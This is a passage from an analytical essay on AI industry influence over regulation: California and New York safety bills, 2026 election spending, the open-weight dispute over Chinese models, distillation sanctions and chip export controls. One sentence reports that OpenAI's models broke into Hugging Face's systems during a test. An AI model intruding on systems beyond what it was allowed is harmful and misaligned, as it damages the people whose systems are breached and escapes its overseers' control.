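A larger worry is that the audits might not be rigorous. Yew and Judge compare AI evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had a strong incentive to rate them generously. Making auditors hostile to developers may not help either. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in Clark and Hadfield's proposed market, warns that rewards that set regulators against companies would damage that market. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for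 rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. That argument doesn't depend on developers choosing their own auditors, so a rule that let them do so would be worth checking for a firm's influence.

### Supporting mild rules to avoid strict ones

A firm might support a weak rule simply because it fears a strong one. This differs from the bootleggers-and-Baptists story, because the firm doesn't need to gain anything over its competitors.

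Yew and Judge argue that, at an earlier stage of this strategy, AI companies use safety evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases to draw regulators towards voluntary standards. Companies present the science of evaluation as rigorous enough to justify trusting their own safety policies, but too young to justify binding law. Yew and Judge cite, among other examples, Amodei's response to SB 1047, in which he gave the immaturity of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They claim that evaluations can also serve to hold off regulation, not that they are useless.

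OpenAI's actions in August 2024 fit this account well. That month it signed a voluntary testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute and wrote against SB 1047. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts such agreements with the industry's general opposition to even a narrow law. Anthropic also signed an agreement, but by then it was leaning towards supporting the bill.

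Yew and Judge write about voluntary practices, so their argument needs an extra step to explain why a firm would support a statute. A mild law could work the same way as a voluntary practice if it satisfies legislators or gives them a gentler text to copy. Something like this happened in New York, where SB 53 became the model for softening the RAISE Act. That doesn't show that Anthropic intended this result. Newsom had already vetoed the stricter bill when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so a company that only wanted to avoid strict rules in California could have stayed silent.

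A firm that supports mild rules as a shield against stricter ones should want a mild federal law that pre-empts, or overrides, state laws. But Public First Action, the advocacy group to which Anthropic has given the most, wants federal laws that leave states free to write their own, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian report on the group's plans. Anthropic's funding is hard to explain if its purpose is to prevent stricter rules, although the company did write in its SB 53 letter that it would ideally prefer federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws. The shield explanation is more plausible for OpenAI, which opposed the strict bill and supported New York's law after Hochul had softened it. National rules could displace both states' laws if Congress chose to pre-empt them.

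### The money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 both sides were spending far more on elections than they had spent on any bill. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-linked political groups. The total includes money for and against regulation.

Leading the Future, the main group against strict regulation, started in August 2025. Its largest donors included a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), citing the group's federal filing, reports that its main committee had raised $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million by 14 October 2026. Of the money paid out, $47 million went to other committees, so adding the main committee's payments to its affiliates' spending would count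 the same money twice.

On the other side, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic's $40 million is about 150 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2023, and is the clearest case so far of the subsidy that Shogren described. However, Anthropic announced its gifts publicly, so they did little to hide its involvement.

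After the November elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which makes its record look better than it is.

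The most direct contest was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. Despite the win, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after protests from OpenAI's employees, and Conway said in October that he would not donate again. Public First also helped Wiener win a seat in Congress. It spent that money after SB 53 became law, so the spending can't explain why the law passed, though it may encourage other legislators to write similar bills.

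Leading the Future's network made little effort to persuade voters about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns by AI-funded groups. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having fought Trump's movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". In Yandle's story the bootlegger borrows the Baptist's argument, but these donors left that argument out and supported candidates on whatever grounds would appeal locally.

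They may have had good reason to avoid the subject. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal filings and found that the two largest networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) adds from the same analysis that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By election day, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Public opinion alone could account for many of the safety candidates' wins, so it is hard to tell from the results what Anthropic's money achieved.

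Both groups are still active. Leading the Future had about $30 million left in November, according to the Russian report, and Public First plans to make AI an issue in the 2028 elections, from the presidential race to state legislative races.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Safety groups, Musk, an actors' union; Anthropic with doubts | Safety groups, unions, Anthropic | Safety advocates; OpenAI and Anthropic after changes | OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly |
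| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z, start-up groups | Technology and business associations | Investors and industry groups | Unclear |
| Sincere public demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from advocates of outside oversight |
| A firm that gains | Doubtful, since no open model was large enough to be covered | Anthropic, slightly | Closed developers, slightly if at all | Auditors; developers too if certificates limit lawsuits |
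| Money, lobbying or drafting | Requests for amendments and a late, qualified letter from Anthropic | A formal letter from Anthropic | Public statements | Reported backing |
| Better result with both groups | No | Perhaps, but the bill was also much milder | Perhaps, with the same doubt | Unknown |
| Details that follow the gain | No, amendments helped open developers | Weak, since changes spared smaller competitors | Weak, since changes helped all large developers | Partly, in SB 813's original defence against lawsuits |
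| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Proposed |

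## Who stood where in the 2026 dispute over open-weight models?

In July 2026 American officials considered banning Chinese open-weight models, and nearly every large American AI company except Anthropic signed a letter defending open weights. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. This dispute was about open weights themselves, whereas earlier ones had mostly been about safety rules that happened to affect open models.

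### From an accusation to an open letter

The dispute started over distillation. According to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, in February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own models. OpenAI gave American lawmakers a similar warning about DeepSeek.

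In April two Republican congressmen, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would have the government identify foreign companies that copy American closed models in this way, and would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. A day later the White House's science office released a memorandum on the same practice, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

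In mid-July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The company called it the world's largest open-weight system and said its performance approached that of Fable, Anthropic's frontier model. Within days there were reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's improvement came from changes to its architecture.

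In his post, quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios said Moonshot had switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He offered no evidence, and the dates leave room for doubt. Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable on 12 June, days after its release, because the Commerce Department suddenly required an export licence for foreign users. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, access returned on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had about three weeks of ordinary access to Fable before K3's release. It could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but the long training run that gives a model its basic abilities must have started earlier.

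Also on 22 July, a new group called the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 start-ups. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* names the email company Proton and Y Combinator among them. The group asked officials not to cut off access to Chinese models, which many young American companies use because they are cheap.

The larger letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July. Nvidia's version lists the 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Andreessen's firm a16z. They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers control over their data. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after release, but opposed prohibiting open models in response. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups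 and researchers get computing power. They distinguished distillation as an ordinary research technique from unlawful copying, and accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for the copying.

The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 within two weeks. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon and SpaceX as signatories, but Anthropic never signed.

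### What Anthropic asked for instead

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his two main fears, because a hostile government could still train a powerful model in secret and criminals would ignore the ban. He added that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

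He was right about who would gain. A closed developer should want a ban on foreign models more than any other measure, because it would stop leakage. But Amodei publicly rejected such a ban and proposed three other measures.

| Proposal | Amodei's reason | How Anthropic could profit | How it would bind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China | Without them, China can't build more powerful models than the United States | Its Chinese competitors would improve more slowly | Hardly at all, since it doesn't sell chips |
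| Crack down on industrial-scale distillation | Distillation lets China build better models than its chips would otherwise allow | Competitors could no longer copy its work cheaply | Hardly at all, unless it had to pay for stronger safeguards |
| Test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Tests can find cyber, biological and alignment risks before release | Open models might find the tests harder to pass | It might have to delay or withdraw its own models |

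The newsletter AI Central observed that the proposals tracked Anthropic's commercial position. That is fair for the proposals on chips and distillation, which together could give Anthropic part of the commercial benefit of a ban by slowing the next Chinese models. But customers could still download the existing Chinese models, so Anthropic would still face competition from K3.

Anthropic adopted its own defences against distillation without waiting for a law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the measures the company reported in October, including limits on suspicious accounts and a system for detecting bulk extraction. Anthropic claimed a 90% to 99% reduction in the reasoning text that outsiders could extract. It acknowledged that the defences cost it revenue and could inconvenience legitimate customers, and it asked other American providers to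 do the same.

These private measures seem to have had some effect. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said that better safeguards against distillation helped delay GLM-5.5, a model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had planned to release in November. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI gained some protection from open competitors without any new rule.

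Mandatory testing is the proposal most likely to hurt Anthropic. In a June essay, Amodei proposed outside audits of models above a compute threshold, based on aircraft safety regulation. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* quotes him as saying that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail. The essay appeared the week Fable launched, and that same week a Commerce Department order cut off access to Fable for most of the world. Amodei was still asking for mandatory testing at the end of July.

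His persistence is some evidence that he means it, though Anthropic might also prefer a test with known standards to another unpublished order. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI". DMVs are the offices that issue American driving licences.

A testing rule could still prevent the release of the best open models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August), Scott Alexander points out an ambiguity in Amodei's statement. Amodei praised open models that "don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If an open model did badly on a test, its developer would have to make the weights themselves safe, even against people who retrain them. Amodei says there may be promising ways to do this, and that tests should settle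 whether open models are riskier. He also supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

### How the sanctions bill treats closed models

The distillation bill is better evidence of commercial influence than Amodei's statement because someone had to choose its definitions. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) protects only closed models with American owners. A company that publishes its weights gets no protection, even if its licence forbids others to train competing models on the outputs.

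The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that specifically prohibit such training. The closed model's owner writes those terms and so helps decide what counts as an attack.

The purpose stated in the bill's title is to stop "foreign adversaries", but the bill defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person that attempts such an attack. A French start-up that trained on a closed American model's answers in breach of its terms would meet that definition. This would help closed developers against competitors from friendly countries while doing little for the stated purpose, which is the kind of detail the fifth check is meant to find. However, the bill doesn't cover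 American companies that do the same thing, and a closed developer writing the bill for itself would have had good reason to include them.

There are also public-interest reasons to act against distillation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that a copied model may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards, and that a hostile military could use it. The center supports action but wants a narrower bill that would spare legitimate research. Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation in his post about Moonshot, saying it plays a vital part in open innovation.

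The closed developers had made their case to the government. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the bill as Congress's first significant response to a fear, shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that imitators would undercut them on price and take their customers. The three companies had begun exchanging information to detect distillation, and the bill's sponsors wanted the government to support such exchanges. None of this proves that the companies drafted the definitions.

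### Where are the Baptists?

Alexander, who counts himself a safety advocate, reported in August that most AI safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral". He knew of none that made open weights a centrepiece of its work. A few had proposed rules that would make open models impossible, but they treated this as an unwanted side effect. Safety advocates had obvious reasons to want limits on open weights, and some defenders of open models suspected them of leading the opposition.

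Alexander gives no list of organisations and admits that he may not be up to date. He also has an interest in clearing his own movement of suspicion. But he admits that safety advocates don't like open weights. He thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, and argues that opposing them now would waste political influence. He expects the government to ban them anyway after the first serious attack with an open model. So his neutrality is partly tactical and might end after such an attack.

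The public positions of named groups mostly fit his account. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause, the Center for AI Policy supported licences, and the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047. All three campaigns could have led to limits on some open models, but none singled out open weights.

Several safety groups have openly supported chip controls. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Progress praised Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, for backing export controls, as Axios (2025) reported. They agree with Amodei on chip controls, but controlling chips is different from banning the models trained on them.

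Members of Congress also proposed general safety rules that could be difficult for open developers to follow. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's bill for testing frontier models before deployment and an AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems. If the shutdown duty covered copies outside the developer's control, it could bring back a problem that had to be fixed in SB 1047.

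National-security politicians are better candidates for the Baptist role than safety groups. Huizenga said it was critical to stop China from stealing American models with "transformative cyber capabilities", according to The Straits Times. That is a public-interest argument, and Yandle's definition doesn't require moral concern about AI specifically. FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, endorsed the bill in June because it would stop China from using distillation to get around chip controls.

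They are still an awkward fit. The bill lists the "economic competitiveness" of American companies among the interests it protects, so helping closed developers is part of its stated purpose. In Yandle's story, the Baptist doesn't intend to help the bootlegger. Also, in the older theory of regulation, interest groups ask for rules and politicians supply them. The distillation campaign looks more like what Smith called a coordinated coalition, in which government brings the groups together. FDD Action fits better because it is outside government, but it endorsed the bill four months after Anthropic and OpenAI complained.

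### The coalition for open models

Some groups that defend open weights clearly meet the first check. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, asked the European Union to protect open development in 2023, and Mozilla urged the Commerce Department to do the same in 2024. Both signed the 2026 letter, and their earlier appeals make it hard to argue that chip makers invented their concern. The Linux Foundation also signed the letter.

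The August letter was signed by a great many businesses but very few organisations acting on principle. The signatories don't include the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had defended openness in 2024, or Creative Commons, which had joined EleutherAI's 2023 appeal. Their absence doesn't mean they changed their minds, since the letter was mainly for companies.

Oddly, Alexander gives one of the strongest arguments for openness as a form of freedom. He writes that only an open model can truly belong to its user, because a closed one is always subject to a company's restrictions. He thinks that if people come to depend on AI for most things, open weights could determine whether they live as independent owners or as "corporate serfs".

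The letter's signatories also argued on security grounds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find faults in models they can inspect. An incident that same month supported their argument. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs, so the company used open models on its own machines. Amodei replied that broad access might not favour defenders in every field. He argued that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

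Several kinds of company have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, which are in greater demand when models are cheaper. Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Baseten host open models for customers. Perplexity, Replit and Notion sell applications and would like to pay less for the models they use. Amazon invested in Anthropic but also sells open models through its Bedrock service, and The State of AI notes that anything that narrows Bedrock's catalogue is bad for Amazon.

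Some of these firms did more than sign the letter. On 27 July, Nvidia and more than 25 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to seek regulatory support for open models. Nvidia had already invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a start-up that signed the letter and released its first open-weight model in October. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, attacked the pricing of closed models in early July while his company was expanding a partnership with Nvidia to build open models for government agencies.

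The letter's details suit these firms, but most also serve the principled groups. More computing power for start-ups and researchers would widen access to AI and increase demand for chips. The wording on distillation would let smaller developers keep using a common technique, and it would help hosts that want good, cheap models to sell.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that the signatories didn't mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, although the threat to Chinese models had prompted the letter. American open-weight developers such as Reflection compete with Chinese ones, so they could gain from a ban on foreign models that didn't cover their own. The start-ups in the Little Tech Association mostly buy models, and they explicitly asked to keep access to Chinese ones. A letter about "American AI leadership" was vague enough for both buyers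 and sellers to sign.

### What does OpenAI's signature change?

Business models alone do not explain who signed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position, with chip makers in favour of open models and frontier developers more sceptical. But OpenAI signed even though it earns most of its money from closed models and a ban on Chinese open models would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. Google also signed, while Anthropic, which makes its money in much the same way, did not.

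Signing the letter probably required little of OpenAI. The letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing weights or to opposing a ban on Chinese models in particular, and it doesn't rule out action against unlawful distillation. OpenAI had also published an open model a year earlier. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but avoided directly opposing a ban, according to Fortune (2026).

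OpenAI and Anthropic were closer on policy than the list of signatories suggests. Both accused Chinese developers of improper distillation and took measures to stop it. Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter, including its approach to distillation. But he objected to its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

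A company that cared only about its image could have signed anyway, as OpenAI did, and avoided being accused of wanting to ban its competitors. Anthropic's refusal therefore fits a real disagreement about safety at least as well as a plan to profit. Anthropic may also have hoped others would secure restrictions while it stayed silent, but Amodei's public rejection of a ban made such restrictions slightly less likely.

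Microsoft, one of the original signatories, sells access to OpenAI's closed frontier models, although Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the original signatories sold access to such a model. Large companies often earn money from both open and closed models, and can support open weights without wanting closed models to lose.

### Did anyone adopt a restriction?

Neither Congress nor the administration appears to have adopted a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by early December 2026. In mid-October, Zhou reported that the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms on it. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the sanctions bill.

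The narrower proposals mostly concerned government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying AI models from certain foreign companies, or software that relies on those models. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from them. Private customers could still use Chinese models under these measures, though a company that sells to the government might drop them from all its products.

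An October bill was weaker on distillation, proposing voluntary standards against it, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a broader safety bill that would let the government block unsafe models, open or closed, and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* by Stan (2026).

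Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required companies to get a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of remote computing, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule doesn't cover publishing weights, but it could slow the developers of the leading open models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, a source told Reuters. Kyle Chan, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks action against distillation will affect some Chinese developers sooner, while limits on computing will do more to delay their largest models.

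The Chinese government may restrict Chinese open weights more directly than the American government does. In October it proposed export controls on models that meet certain technical thresholds, including 10²⁶ training operations or two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the controls would not cover access through websites and paid interfaces. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size could need permission for an open release but still be available as a paid service.

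Companies must already register some exports while the government considers the draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. American developers of closed models would gain from strict controls of this kind, although there is no sign that they asked for them.

### Which side fits the checks?

The suspected campaign to ban Chinese models and the campaign against distillation had different supporters, so the table treats them separately.

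| Check | Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Sanctions for distillation | Defence of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere public demand | Some national-security politicians, but no safety group among those named above | National-security politicians and FDD Action | EleutherAI, Mozilla and other supporters of open development |
| A firm that gains | Closed developers and American open-weight developers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Chip makers, hosts and application companies |
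| Money, lobbying or drafting | None visible from Anthropic, which publicly rejected a ban | Warnings to lawmakers and shared information | Two letters, a new alliance and investment in open models |
| Better result with both groups | No general ban | No law by mid-November | Unknown, since a ban might have failed anyway |
| Details that follow the gain | No text of a general ban to examine | Fairly strong, since the bill protects only closed models | Partly, in the requests for computing power and the silence on China |

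The defenders of openness meet more of the checks for a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition than the alliance they suspected between closed developers and safety groups. The defenders have principled supporters with a long record, firms that would clearly profit, and an organised public campaign. The suspected alliance has a firm that could gain from the rule but said it didn't want it, and its safety groups were mostly neutral.

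It is less clear how much the defenders' campaign achieved. The administration was already divided when the defenders wrote their letters, because Sacks had championed open models while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying. Zhou reports that Sacks later suggested companies' own defences against distillation might reduce the need for government action. A ban might have failed for those reasons even if Nvidia and Microsoft had stayed silent.

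The campaign for sanctions on distillation is much closer to Yandle's pattern. It has sincere advocates, closed developers that gain, and a bill whose definitions favour those developers. Judging by the bill's text, the campaign therefore fits the fifth check better than the defenders' letter does. But its Baptists worry mainly about China, and the bill would not penalise a Chinese company that trained an open model without copying an American one.

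## Do the alliances for limits on chips and on the pace of training fit better?

Unlike the sanctions bill, chip export controls affect Chinese developers whether or not they copy anyone, because every developer needs chips. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and the best AI chips are American designs, sold mainly by Nvidia. A developer with too few chips trains smaller models or releases them later, which leaves customers with a weaker alternative to closed American models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore gain from chip controls that don't mention open weights.

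### Have the controls slowed Chinese open models?

The controls have not stopped Chinese open models from catching up. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing Chinese open-weight models with 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones with 36.5%. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the best Chinese open models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

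One reason is that Chinese companies could get around the controls. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. One company, Megaspeed, built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

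The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports on a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in the weights of leading Chinese open models. The fingerprints suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. They can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

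Chinese companies do behave as if the controls hurt them. They rented chips in other countries, and when the American government restricted that in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". But nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips, and distillation complicates the comparison because it gets more out of the same computing power. Nobody seems to have measured whether a shortage in China lets closed American developers charge more or sell more, so that part of the argument rests on the economics of raising rivals' costs.

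### The diffusion rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control where companies could build large AI data centres. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains how the rule divided countries into three groups. Chip buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries faced almost no limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained closed. A buyer anywhere else could get about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, and more if it met security conditions.

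The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless they were going to an approved user in an allied country. Open weights were exempt. Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*).

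Only closed models needed a licence, and each better open release would have freed more closed models from the requirement. A closed developer trying to hurt open competitors would have written the opposite. The exemption for open weights also had a practical reason. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can't reach published weights and have to work at other points in the chain.

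The administration defended the rule on national security grounds. BIS quoted Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, saying that the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. Anthropic supported the rule that April and asked for a lower limit on unlicensed chips for the middle group of countries. The rule would have made it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to get computing power, but it would also have required export licences for Anthropic's own largest models.

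Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft asked the new Trump administration to loosen it for the middle group. Microsoft's objection is a little surprising, because the rule was fairly generous to big American cloud companies. With government approval, they could build data centres in most of the world as long as they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. The administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

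### The GAIN AI Act

Later in 2025 Microsoft supported a different restriction, on its own chip supplier. According to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have required companies to certify that they had met American demand before they exported advanced chips to China. The sponsor was Jim Banks, a Republican senator and prominent critic of China, and Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* reports that senators from both parties introduced it.

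Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that Microsoft backed the bill publicly, Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that it did too, and Meta and Google took no position. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that Anthropic also supported the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the safety groups that had praised Howard Lutnick's support for export controls, campaigned for it as well.

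Amazon and Microsoft would have gained even if Chinese AI posed no danger, because chips were scarce and the bill would have moved them ahead of Chinese customers in the queue. They and Anthropic also liked a clause that would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). This would have helped the cloud companies equip their foreign data centres. The clause can be defended on security grounds, since officials may reasonably trust Microsoft more than an unknown buyer. But it would have loosened export controls for the companies that were asking to tighten them for others, which is good evidence under the fifth check.

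Nvidia objected that the bill was needless interference in the market and, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, warned that it could stifle competition. Nvidia had an obvious interest in choosing its own customers, but others also doubted that the bill was necessary. White House officials, including David Sacks, told Banks that it would have little effect because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports. The Brookings critique argued that clean energy and skilled engineers would do more for America's lead in AI.

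The bill would have given American open-weight developers the same priority as closed ones, so it would have hurt only foreign open models. Congress left it out of the defence law it passed in December 2025. That month Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links the decision to Trump's strong relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

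### Where chip policy stands in late 2026

Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling chips to China, left Nvidia in November 2026 amid a scandal connected to Megaspeed. Days later, the Commerce Department published its rule on remote access to chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that the licence requirement starts at computing power equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

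That limit is low. In three months, 750 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. With that much computing power, a Chinese developer could still adapt an existing model but would struggle to train a new frontier model.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers with headquarters in the United States, which should help American cloud companies compete with local ones. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the limit on remote access has no such exemption. An American company would need a licence to rent the same amount of computing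 power to Chinese customers from a data centre abroad. If cloud companies had shaped the rule, they would probably have asked for an exemption there too.

The rule's origin also suggests that security officials were in charge. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule "to the bitter end".

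Nvidia has stopped shipping even the chips it may legally sell to China, which brought in $2.4 billion in its last quarter. The November rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule. The new controls could still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and WilmerHale questions whether existing law authorizes BIS to regulate rented computing.

### Whom does a compute threshold spare?

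If established firms shape regulation, we would expect it to burden newcomers. Compute thresholds seem to do the opposite, because they apply only to companies that can afford enormous training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of their rated speed, which costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

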